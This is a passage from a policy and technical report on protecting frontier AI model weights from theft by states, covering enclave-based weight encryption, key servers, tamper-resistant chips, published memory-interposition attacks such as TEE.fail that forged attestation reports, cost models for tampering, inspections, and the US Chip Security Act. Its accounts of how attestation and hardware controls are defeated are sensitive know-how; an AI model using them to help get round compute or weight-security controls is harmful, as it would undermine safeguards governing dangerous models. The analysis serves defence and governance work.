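The promise of market access is most persuasive to customers who can't otherwise buy the chips, because a company that can already get them without a licence has no reason to want one. Using licences to justify more exports also carries a risk. If a state bought licensed chips that it couldn't have obtained before and then found a way around the licence, it would have more hardware for running a stolen model than it would have had without the scheme.

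## Encrypting weights so that only approved chips can run them

Weight encryption works on the developer's chips, unlike location checks, meters and licences, which have to be on the thief's. A thief who has neither the key nor a readable copy of the weights can't use the encrypted file on any chip, whether it is an old graphics card, a smuggled H100 or a Huawei Ascend.

### How a chip gets the key

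Weights normally have to be decrypted before a chip can compute with them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by computing on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes it as too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed. Confidential computing instead keeps the decrypted weights inside an enclave, an isolated environment that neither the machine's operator nor an intruder should be able to look into.

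Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic set out a reference design that works roughly as follows.

1. The developer encrypts the finished weights with a data key and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. A second key, which stays on a key server, encrypts the data key.
2. A host machine copies the encrypted file and starts an enclave. The program inside does nothing except load and run models, and it contains no secrets, since anyone could take it apart to look for them.
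3. The enclave sends the key server an attestation of its identity and software, together with a temporary public key.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurements with those it has approved.
5. If they match, the server decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only that enclave can open the reply.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

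In step 4, the server should also check whose machine sent the request. Anyone can buy a genuine Nvidia chip, and if the loading program is open source, anyone can run an exact copy of it. A thief's machine could therefore pass a check that covered only the hardware and software. The thief could not read the weights but would have a working copy of the model. The developer can prevent this by approving only specific chips.

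The loading program has to be trustworthy too, because it can read everything. Whoever compiles it could add a few lines of code that leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each party build the program from the same source code and check that the resulting programs are identical.

### Extending the enclave to the accelerator

Enclaves were first developed for a computer's main processor (CPU), but large models run on accelerators. An accelerator with native enclave support isolates its own memory, attests its own state and turns off debugging tools that could reveal the weights. In the strictest version, only the accelerator can use the decryption key, and the CPU passes along data that it can't read.

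Nvidia's GPUs normally use two enclaves, one on the CPU and one on the GPU. The CPU enclave decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for transfer to the GPU. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the weights then go into a protected region of GPU memory, where hardware firewalls block access by the host's operating system and the cloud company's administrators.

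A developer can extend the CPU's enclave to an accelerator that lacks native support. Either the hardware lets only the enclave communicate with the accelerator, or the enclave covers the whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", because the weights are sent to the accelerator unencrypted. The accelerator's own memory still needs some protection.

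The weaker approach matters because large developers don't use only Nvidia chips. According to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter by elsiejang1, Google's own accelerators do not yet support confidential computing, and Anthropic runs models on Google, Amazon and Nvidia chips. If the same weights are on several kinds of chip, a thief can attack whichever protects them least.

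Until recently, model size was another obstacle. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reported that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over multiple GPUs. Nvidia now supports it across up to eight B200s or B300s in one server, with encrypted links between them. Eight B200s have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, so the example model fits at one byte per parameter.

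### Four thefts

| What the thief takes | Does encryption stop them from running the model? |
|---|---|
| The stored file | Yes, on any chip, unless they get the key later |
| The file and its key | No |
| Readable weights from training or research | No |
| A protected server | Yes if it loses power and the key server refuses a new request; not while it keeps running |

Encryption protects model weights best while they are stored. A standard 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so guessing it is hopeless even with every AI chip in the world. But a thief can keep the encrypted file and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack. Changing the key after a theft protects only the developer's own copies, because the old key still opens the stolen one. To prevent the old key from leaking, the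 developer would have to destroy every copy of it.

A thief who steals the key along with the encrypted weights defeats the system completely, and the key is much easier to copy out. The example model's file takes 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, long enough that someone might notice, while the key is only 32 bytes.

An attacker may not need to find the key to decrypt the weights. In one scenario from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the attacker takes over a developer's administrator account at a cloud company, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits the key server's policy to let themselves decrypt the file. A developer that runs its own key server avoids this risk but has to build and defend the server.

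The key server is safest inside the enclave, because the key then never exists outside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights effectively requires this for its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. This design is hard to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage for the key.

An attacker can also exploit an old enclave program with a known flaw if the key server still approves it. The attacker starts that version, lets it obtain the key and then uses the flaw to read the weights. Developers therefore have to withdraw approval from flawed versions quickly. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights.

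Encrypting weights during inference doesn't protect them if they were readable at an earlier stage. People who train, fine-tune or study a model normally work with readable weights, and a thief could steal the model from a single forgotten backup made during that period. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training outside their design but note that a developer could either secure the training servers as well as possible and destroy the readable copies afterwards, or train the model inside enclaves.

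*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that enclaves could in principle protect a model from its first training run to its final use, though protecting it during inference is easier. Training in an enclave still has practical difficulties. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Nvidia's confidential mode turns off detailed profiling of the GPU's work, which engineers use to make training faster. It also blocks direct transfers between GPU memory and the network, so data going to another server has to pass through both servers' CPUs. A training run across thousands of servers depends heavily on those transfers.

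In the fourth theft, a state takes a whole protected server, perhaps by seizing the data centre. Unplugging the server clears the weights from its memory, and it has to request the key again when it restarts. The developer can refuse if it knows about the seizure. If the power stays on, the model stays loaded. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that attestation typically happens once, at startup, so a running server may go on answering requests for the state that seized it.

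The state could then use the model without being able to copy it. It could also try to extract the weights from the hardware. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that someone with physical access may recover readable weights from GPU memory even when confidential computing is on.

### Deployment in 2025 and 2026

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer some form of confidential computing, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for it on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chip generations. Google Cloud advertises protected GPU machines for inference, fine-tuning and work with "sensitive models".

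One commercial use is selling a model to customers who won't send their data to an outside service. Nvidia has published a design in which the model arrives encrypted at the customer's data centre and its developer keeps control of the weights. Fortanix (2026), a security company, quotes an engineer at ElevenLabs who says the arrangement lets governments, hospitals and banks run ElevenLabs' text-to-speech models on their own servers.

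The evidence is less direct for frontier models. Anthropic helped write the reference design, but the paper doesn't say whether Anthropic runs its model Claude this way. A cloud company's offer shows only that a developer could protect its weights this way, and support for fine-tuning doesn't show that anyone has trained a frontier model from scratch inside enclaves.

US export policy briefly seemed likely to create more demand. Petrie and colleagues describe a January 2025 rule that would have required extensive security, starting in 2026, at certain foreign data centres running export-controlled frontier models. The government withdrew the rule in May 2025 (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

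### What it costs in speed

The B200 figures below come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance*, and the B300 figures from Nvidia.

| Work | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with well-configured software | 4 or 8 B200s | about 1.5 to 3% |
| Inference with unmodified software | 1 B200 | 34 to 39% |
| Inference, Nvidia's tests | B300s | 1 to 7.5% |
| Training, 16-bit or tuned mixture of experts | 8 B200s | 11 to 13% |
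| Training, 8-bit | 8 B200s | 24% |

Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic on the chip. Most of the slowdown comes from communication, since the CPU needs about 12 microseconds longer to send each command to the GPU, and the GPUs must encrypt what they send one another. The slowdown is large with unmodified software because the program waits for each new token to be copied back to the CPU before it continues, which leaves the GPU idle. Moving that copying to a separate process reduced the slowdown on one GPU to less than 1 per cent.

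The slowdown also depends on the type of request. On eight B200s, it was about 14 per cent when answers were 256 tokens long but only 1 per cent at 2,048 tokens. Nvidia's headline claim of up to 98 per cent of normal performance is close to the best of its own results, which showed an average loss of about 5 per cent with short prompts and 3 per cent with long ones. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss of throughput, although the larger of two models reached its maximum load sooner in confidential mode.

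For the national service of 2,500 chips described earlier, a 3 per cent loss would mean buying about 80 more chips for roughly $4 million. A 39 per cent loss would mean buying 1,600 more for $80 million. Cost is a weak reason to leave inference unprotected if the developer has the right software.

The effect on training is harder to judge, because the measurement covers a single server and doesn't include traffic between servers. A 13 per cent slowdown would turn a 100-day run into one of 113 days. The B200 study also didn't test whether the protection works. Independent measurements would be useful, since Nvidia sells the hardware and the B200 study comes from the company Confidential.ai.

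### A leased model with a meter and an off-switch

Once a model can run only inside an enclave, its owner can attach conditions to its use. In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated this by running COVIDNet, a small medical-imaging network, on someone else's computer. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a "custodian" who owns the model and a "borrower" who runs it but must not see the weights.

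1. The custodian supplies a server with an Intel enclave and sets the number of requests the borrower may make.
2. The enclave starts without a model, contacts the custodian's server and attests its software.
3. The custodian sends the model over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
4. Before each answer, the enclave asks the custodian's server whether any of the allowance is left.
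5. When the allowance runs out, the borrower has to ask for more. If the custodian switches off its own server, the enclave refuses all further requests.

Unlike an ordinary usage meter, the enclave counts requests to one known model. The off-switch would also help if a state seized a running server, because the model would stop answering as soon as the custodian cut it off. But the system requires a permanent connection, so an isolated data centre could not use it, and a borrower that relied on the model would have to trust the custodian not to withdraw access.

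Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) suggests that the United States could lease advanced models to its allies in this way. It adds that the demonstration may not be deployable as it stands, because it ran on CPUs and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. Gomes cites tests in which GPUs ran DeepSeek models about 12 times as fast as CPUs. Current Nvidia enclaves remove much of the speed problem, but a leased frontier model would still need protection from attacks by a hardware owner with physical access.

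### Releasing weights only to governed chips

So far, the developer has decided whether to encrypt a model and who may run it. Some governance proposals would require encryption and tie the weights to chips that enforce agreed rules. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* lists this as a possible use of flexHEG, the sealed, updatable hardware discussed in the section on licences.

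In the version Petrie and colleagues develop in their 2025 report, the hardware that trained a model would encrypt the weights before releasing them, and only specified flexHEG devices could decrypt them. If nobody, including the developer, ever had a readable copy, this would close the gap that the third theft exploits. The receiving devices could also enforce certain safeguards while the model runs. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading state could give a rival permanent, private use of a model on such devices without letting the rival copy it or remove its safeguards.

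Gomes proposes a similar rule under which frontier models could run only as specific, attested copies. Research prototypes already provide part of the technology by preventing anyone from duplicating a running enclave. One of them, Keyfort, can move an enclave to another machine with a 0.7-second interruption, but that figure is for enclaves with at most 16 kilobytes of stored state, which is far smaller than a 1 TB model.

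Other proposals bind the model to hardware more tightly, or more loosely:

- *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for research on devices that hold the weights and perform only a fixed set of operations. With no operating system or drivers, they would give an attacker much less to exploit.
- *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from the company Taalas that have one model's weights permanently built in. The customer has no weights file to lose, but anyone who steals the chip has a working model.
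- Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, alter the model itself so that it works properly only on certain hardware, or resists compression. A thief who had to run the example model at 16 bits instead of four would need four times as much memory. Clifford and colleagues present this as a deterrent, since a thief can get around it with enough work on the model.

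None of these measures can recall an unencrypted copy. The copy runs without a key, so a key server can't block it, and encrypting the original later doesn't change it. The same is true of published models such as Mistral Large 4. Gomes accepts that open-weight models are in circulation and that no single country is likely to contain them, and notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025.

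Gomes also accepts that older chips will stay outside any such system for years, but argues that rules for new hardware are still worthwhile, comparing them to the gradual phase-out of leaded petrol. This is a reasonable argument for controlling large amounts of computing power. It is weaker for a particular stolen model because, unlike a tank of petrol, which burns only once, one unencrypted file can supply every uncovered chip with enough memory. A government could require covered chips to reject unencrypted weights, but that would also block ordinary open-weight models, and the thief could still use uncovered chips.

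## Tampering by an owner with the resources of a state

Location checks, meters and licences depend on keys and firmware that the chip's owner must not be able to read or change. Weight encryption does too, but it usually runs on chips that the developer or its cloud company controls. A state that runs a stolen model on its own premises can take the chips apart without interference.

### When the attacker owns the chip

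Commercial chip security normally works alongside locks and guards. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) mentions restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as ways to protect machines in a data centre. The guards and technicians can't be relied on to stop an owner who tampers with the chips, because they work for the owner.

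Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that an enclave separates the parties that run the chip, secure it, and control the data. A state with a stolen model runs the chip and controls the data, so only the manufacturer is left to oppose it, and the manufacturer no longer has access to the hardware.

A state that owns a chip can study its defences for as long as the chip is useful, whereas the manufacturer must settle on them before the chip ships. O'Gara and colleagues note that some of the necessary tools are getting cheaper, including electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them. Chip factories use similar methods to find faults, so a state with a chip industry probably already has the equipment and trained staff. But chips keep gaining smaller features and more layers of wiring, which makes a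 particular circuit harder to find and reach.

A state can destroy some of its chips to learn how to attack the rest. If it diverted 1,000 chips and ruined 200 in a laboratory, the other 800 could still run 50 copies of the example model. It could also practise on legally bought chips without alerting anyone.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state openly breaking a treaty might assign thousands of technical experts to tampering, and that even a secret effort might involve hundreds of people. They also warn that a state that helps design or make the protective hardware could introduce weaknesses that are very hard to find.

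### Evidence, resistance and response

Protections against tampering differ in what happens when someone attacks the hardware. In the definitions O'Gara and colleagues use, a tamper-resistant design makes an attack too expensive for some attackers but not for every relevant one. A tamper-evident design lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack happened, but doesn't prevent it. A tamper-responding design detects the attack and reacts, for example by deleting its keys or disabling the chip. A tamper-proof design is one that no relevant attacker has the capabilities and budget to defeat.

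Current accelerators are certified to a modest standard. FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware, has four levels. According to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, the H100 passed at Level 2, which for physical security mainly means that tampering must leave evidence. Level 4 requires hardware that detects and responds to intrusion. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four Level 4 devices, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM device.

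Nvidia makes stronger claims about firmware than about physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU will "always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware", because circuits on the chip use a fused key to check the firmware at startup. But Petrie and Aarne point out that Secure Boot does not fully withstand physical attacks. Electrical interference at startup can make some chips accept unsigned firmware, though designers can reduce this risk by repeating the check. Petrie and Aarne also note that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing was secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

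Adapting a Level 4 enclosure to an AI chip would be difficult. Much of the research on protective hardware concerns smart cards and other small chips that use little power, whereas a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. The enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. False alarms are also a problem if the response to tampering destroys the chip. At one false alarm per 1,000 chips a year, a cluster of 145,000 chips would lose 145 a year.

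Enclosing a whole rack would be easier than enclosing each chip, but each successful attack would then free more hardware. With 72 chips per rack, an attacker would need to open about 2,000 enclosures to free 145,000 chips, but opening one would free enough chips for four copies of the example model.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery. The device derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences in its enclosure, so damage to the enclosure changes the key. This protects stored secrets well, but disabling the chip itself is harder. The designer could encrypt the firmware so that a damaged device can't start, but Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker who obtained one readable copy could unlock every device. A single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

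Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. They find it hard to estimate the cost of attacking each additional device, which is the figure that matters most for large clusters.

### The attacks published in 2025

Two groups of researchers showed in 2025 that physical access can defeat confidential computing on server processors. Their three attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, all place a device between the processor and its memory. According to SecurityWeek, the first two work only with DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works with the DDR5 memory in newer servers.

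Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that the equipment for the last attack cost less than $1,000 and that a hobbyist could assemble it from second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had all current security updates and a fully trusted status. With such a key, they could sign false reports that software was running inside an enclave. They also extracted secret keys from protected software on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, despite a newer feature meant to prevent similar attacks.

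The result extends to Nvidia's accelerators because their confidential mode relies on an enclave on the main processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that the protected virtual machine on the processor has full authority to configure the GPU. A remote verifier checks two reports, one from each chip. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They could then run GPU work without protection while passing Nvidia's check. They did not need to extract the GPU's key, so the experiment is little evidence of how well Nvidia protects it.

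Forged reports are a serious problem for weight encryption if a hostile owner holds an approved server. The owner could use one to request the decryption key, then load the weights on an unprotected machine. A single success would give the state a readable copy that it could run on every chip it has. Leasing a model to a rival state, as discussed in the previous section, therefore looks unsafe on this hardware.

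The chip companies do not dispute the results, but say their products were never meant to stop such attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel likewise keeps its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. That position is reasonable for customers who trust the data centre's physical security, but it means the companies have not promised the protection that a control on a state's own chips would need.

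Existing processors will probably stay vulnerable. Their main weakness is that they encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time, which reveals patterns to someone watching the memory. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no update to the processor's internal code can change this. *TEE Anchor* (2026) agrees that a fix requires new hardware, and notes that an earlier design for consumer processors resisted this kind of attack because it varied the encryption with every write. This protection was dropped from the server design so that much more memory could be encrypted.

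Some services have responded by accepting only machines in known data centres, or specific processors known to be in secure places. This helps a developer protect model weights from theft, but it doesn't help a regulator check the location of a hostile owner's chips, because that check depends on a key that the owner might extract.

Research on governance can also leave out physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to prove facts about AI models with Intel and Nvidia hardware, excludes attacks that tap the memory or physically swap GPUs. Its proofs could be useful between a company and its auditor, but they would be much weaker evidence about a state that owns the servers.

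### One chip or every chip

An attacker must repeat a per-chip break, such as opening an enclosure or disconnecting a meter, on each chip. A universal break, once found, works on every chip of the same design. For instance, an owner with a program that exploits a software flaw can run it across a whole cluster.

Universal breaks occur even in the parts of a chip meant to be most trustworthy. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a flaw that Google reported in February 2025 in how AMD processors check the signature on microcode, the code that controls their basic operations. The flaw made it possible to load malicious microcode. A state is always a privileged user of hardware it owns, and an advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council describes a critical flaw in DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop AI computer, that let privileged users reach protected areas of the chip.

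Manufacturers can fix such flaws with a software update, but only if the owner installs it. A state that wants to use the flaw will keep the old version. Rollback protection doesn't prevent this, because it stops owners from returning to an old version after updating but doesn't make them update. If renewing the chip's licence required newer firmware, the owner would eventually have to update, unless the flaw also let them bypass the licence check.

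Someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could make altered firmware look genuine on every chip that trusts the key. Petrie notes that the attacker might not have to steal the key, because an employee could introduce a back door or sign a modified version of the firmware.

The number of chips that a state has to attack also depends on the control:

| Control | What the state must break |
|---|---|
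| Location verification | one key for each chip whose position it wants to fake |
| Usage meter | each chip whose use it wants to hide |
| Offline licence | each chip it wants to run without permission |
| Weight encryption | one approved machine, if that yields readable weights |
| Any control that relies on signed firmware | the manufacturer's signing key, once for all chips that accept it |

The table assumes that a registry records a different key for every chip. If the verifier checked only that a reply came from some genuine chip, someone who stole one key could use it to fake replies from thousands of chips. Chuang and colleagues found a similar weakness in Secret, a blockchain service whose machines all shared one master key. They obtained the key for the whole network by attacking a single machine.

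O'Gara and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could use several different designs so that no single flaw exposes every chip to tampering. They add that replacing chips every few years interrupts an attacker's work. Both measures help less against a state running a small inference site, because it can choose whichever design it has already broken, including an old one.

### The cost of an attack

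A simple formula separates the two kinds of break:

total cost = fixed cost + (cost per chip × number of chips)

The fixed cost covers finding a method, buying equipment and ruining chips in practice attempts. The cost per chip covers the labour and materials needed to repeat the attack. No published estimate exists of either cost for a state attacking an accelerator, so the figures below are illustrative and assume a fixed cost of $10 million plus $5,000 per chip. The last column uses the earlier figure of $50,000 per chip, including servers and networking.

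| Chips | Possible use | Fixed cost | Repeated cost | Total | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | one copy of the example model | $10 million | $80,000 | about $10 million | $0.8 million |
| 5,000 | a large national service | $10 million | $25 million | $35 million | $250 million |
| 145,000 | a very large training run | $10 million | $725 million | $735 million | about $7 billion |

For a small site, nearly all the money goes on developing the attack. If the cost per chip rose tenfold, to $50,000, the total for 16 chips would rise only from about $10.1 million to $10.8 million. The total for 145,000 chips would rise from $735 million to more than $7 billion. Making each chip expensive to attack therefore deters a covert training cluster much more than a small covert inference site.

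A state that has stolen a frontier model will compare the cost of the attack with the value of using the model, which someone else may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The attack could therefore be worthwhile even at the small site, where it costs more than 12 times as much as the chips. The state may also have already developed the attack for another purpose, in which case tampering with 16 more chips would cost only $80,000.

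The $735 million for the training cluster would add only about 10 per cent to its hardware budget, so the expense alone might not deter a rich state. Labour could be a bigger obstacle. If each chip took a full day, one technician would need 16 working days for 16 chips and roughly 660 working years for 145,000. The state could hire hundreds of technicians, but more people would know about the operation and the laboratories would be harder to hide.

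Failed attempts would widen the difference. If half of all attempts ruin a chip worth $30,000, each working chip requires an average of two attempts and one ruined chip, which cost $40,000 together. The cost for 145,000 working chips rises to about $5.8 billion, and the state must start with 290,000 chips. The small site must start with only 32 chips, and its total cost is still less than $11 million.

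O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in data centres, which is some evidence that workers can modify AI hardware on an industrial scale. Those cards presumably had no enclosure designed to destroy them, so the work was much easier than defeating a tamper-responding chip. Still, the reports suggest that an attack that has to be repeated on each chip could become routine once someone had reduced it to factory steps.

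Once a state has found a universal break, freeing each chip costs almost nothing. If finding one cost $100 million, ten times as much as developing the per-chip method, it would be cheaper for any state that wanted to free more than 18,000 chips. Freeing the 27,000 needed for a million agents would cost $145 million chip by chip, or $100 million with the universal break. Good enclosures can make per-chip attacks expensive, but this gives a large user more reason to look for a flaw in the firmware.

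### Detection without perfect resistance

Hardware may not have to withstand tampering by a state if breaking the rules is costly and likely to be noticed. Petrie and Aarne argue that a system is secure enough when most actors, in most circumstances, would lose more than they gain by getting around it. They would combine the hardware with random inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped deceive regulators, as an example of large-scale deception by a company.

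This argument is fairly strong for a large cluster that inspectors can visit. Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips and has tampered with 5,000 of them. If each inspection reliably reveals tampering, checking ten chips at random gives a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. The seals don't need to be perfect. Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals on nuclear material were apparently breakable, but they think secretly defeating the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips would be much harder. Video cameras, which most data centres already have, would make it harder still.

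The chance of detection falls sharply if the state has tampered with only 16 of the 10,000. A random check of 100 chips then has about a 15 per cent chance of finding one, and inspectors would need to check more than 1,300 to reach 90 per cent. The state could also report the 16 as lost or broken, which would not look strange because hardware failures are common in large clusters. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Inspectors could demand to see every broken chip, but they could not examine chips reported as lost.

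Tamper evidence such as a broken seal has no value if inspectors can't reach the chips, for example in a closed military laboratory. A chip could regularly send a signed message that its enclosure was intact, and the verifier would notice if the messages stopped. However, as with a missed location check, the verifier would not know whether the owner had opened the chip or unplugged it, and could not inspect it to find out.

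Intelligence agencies or a defector might still discover the site. They are more likely to find a project that employs hundreds of people than a small team with two servers. Discovery would deter the state only if it led to a penalty the state cares about. Losing access to new chips could deter a country that buys them openly, but matters much less to one that export controls already exclude.

Petrie and Aarne compare their approach with the Biological Weapons Convention, and say that short-notice inspections under it made secret violations harder. The convention's history is not encouraging, because it has no routine inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining.

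If inspectors can't reach a chip, its hardware must resist the owner or disable itself. Tamper response is more useful than tamper evidence in this case because it can destroy the chip with no one else present. The state would have to spend more on research and sacrifice more chips before it had a reliable way to defeat the protection. This could delay a small inference site, perhaps long enough to matter if the stolen model soon became outdated. Once the method worked, though, the state would need to repeat it on only a few chips.

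## What the US chip-security bills require

Chip companies have little commercial reason to defend a chip against its buyer, so strong protection against tampering will probably depend on what governments require. The main US proposal, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require a way of checking whether someone has diverted an exported AI chip. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act in the annual defence bill but had not released the final text.

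### From start-up licences to location checks

In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

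The bills that followed included only the tracking part. Senator Tom Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced on 8 May as S. 1705, required location verification for exported chips but no licence at start-up. A week later, eight House members from both parties introduced their own version, H.R. 3447, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Foster is a cosponsor of the House bill.

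S. 1705 allowed for stronger controls later. Commerce had a year to study further mechanisms, including "workload verification methods," which could have led to checks on what a chip runs, and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, which could have led to slowing or disabling smuggled chips. If Commerce found any of these mechanisms appropriate, it had to require them within two years of finishing the study.

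The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft from July 2025, dropped both items from the study. It also narrowed the study's purpose from preventing the unauthorised use of chips to detecting their diversion. This matters for stolen weights because a thief can misuse a chip without moving it. The redraft also doubled the first deadline to a year, listed acceptable ways to check on a chip, and added a waiver and a clause about kill switches.

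In August 2025, Representative Bill Huizenga drafted a similar text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), for that year's defence bill. The draft was visibly unfinished, with a bracketed question about which record Commerce was supposed to keep and a report on a two-year study due after one year. The Act did not become law that year.

On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version by 42 votes to 0. According to Rehman, this version required mechanisms that could reveal illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". Three months later, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) offered another text for the next defence bill. It replaced that phrase with a condition that the requirements follow the Commerce Department's recommendations to Congress, giving the department more control over how strict they are. By mid-October, the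 full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, as Cooper and Burke note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

The Act gained support in November, after reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and the company says it follows the law. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the controversy led members of both parties to seek stricter export controls in the defence bill.

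Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that his was the last approval needed to attach them to the defence package. Her unnamed sources said the three bills had undergone "minimal changes". Congress still has to pass the package, but has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

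The June amendment is probably the best guide to what the law will require. It fits Eastland's description of the agreed measure, under which exported chips would need either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". But it leaves so many choices to Commerce that replacing a "may" with a "shall" in the final text could significantly change the requirements.

### How the requirements changed

The table compares S. 1705 with Huizenga's two texts.

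| | S. 1705, May 2025 | House draft, August 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| What the mechanism must do | verify the chip's location | permit location verification | show whether the chip has reached a forbidden destination |
| Accepted methods | any that verify location | inspections, company declarations, timed signals, others | similar list |
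| Reports of suspected diversion | compulsory | compulsory | Commerce may require them |
| Stronger mechanisms later | compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | compulsory if Commerce identifies any | Commerce may require them |
| Study of workload checks | yes | not named | not named |
| Waiver | none | 7 days' notice to Congress | 30 days' notice to Congress |

All three texts apply when a company exports a chip, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip delivered before the rules take effect would therefore apparently need no mechanism if it stayed in the same place with the same user. The texts identify chips by their export classification, chiefly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them.

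Huizenga's June amendment limits the requirement to products designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors and network switches, and requires Commerce to keep the definition up to date. Consumer graphics cards would be exempt, even though workshops have rebuilt them for data centres.

Under the August 2025 draft, Commerce could waive the Act's requirements only if it had first extended US export controls to competing foreign chips and this had not solved the problem of foreign competition. The June amendment allows a waiver only if Commerce finds that the mechanisms are an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that its other export powers have not dealt with foreign chips outside the Act. Commerce must also give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions are demanding, but if enough untracked chips from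 companies such as Huawei were on sale abroad, Commerce could try to use the waiver to drop tracking for American chips.

#### Deadlines

If the president signs the defence bill on 31 December 2026, the June amendment would give Commerce until late July 2027 to tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to use, until late September to propose rules, and until the end of 2027 to bring them into force. With the same signing date, S. 1705 would have required location verification by the end of June 2027.

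The rules must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. Timed replies from existing chips could qualify, but secure on-chip meters probably would not, since Ansari rated them as still needing research.

Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. The first study of improvements would be due at the end of 2028, and Commerce could then take until the end of 2030 to require any of them. Rehman thinks very advanced AI may arrive before some of the Act's deadlines, but notes that the deadlines are upper limits and wants people to press Commerce to act sooner.

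The study must estimate what it would cost to tamper with chips "at-scale" or get around the controls in other ways. Nobody has yet published such an estimate for a state attacker, so the study could be valuable even if it led to no new requirements.

#### Inspections and declarations instead of signals

The June amendment gives Commerce four kinds of mechanism to choose from:

1. Periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site.
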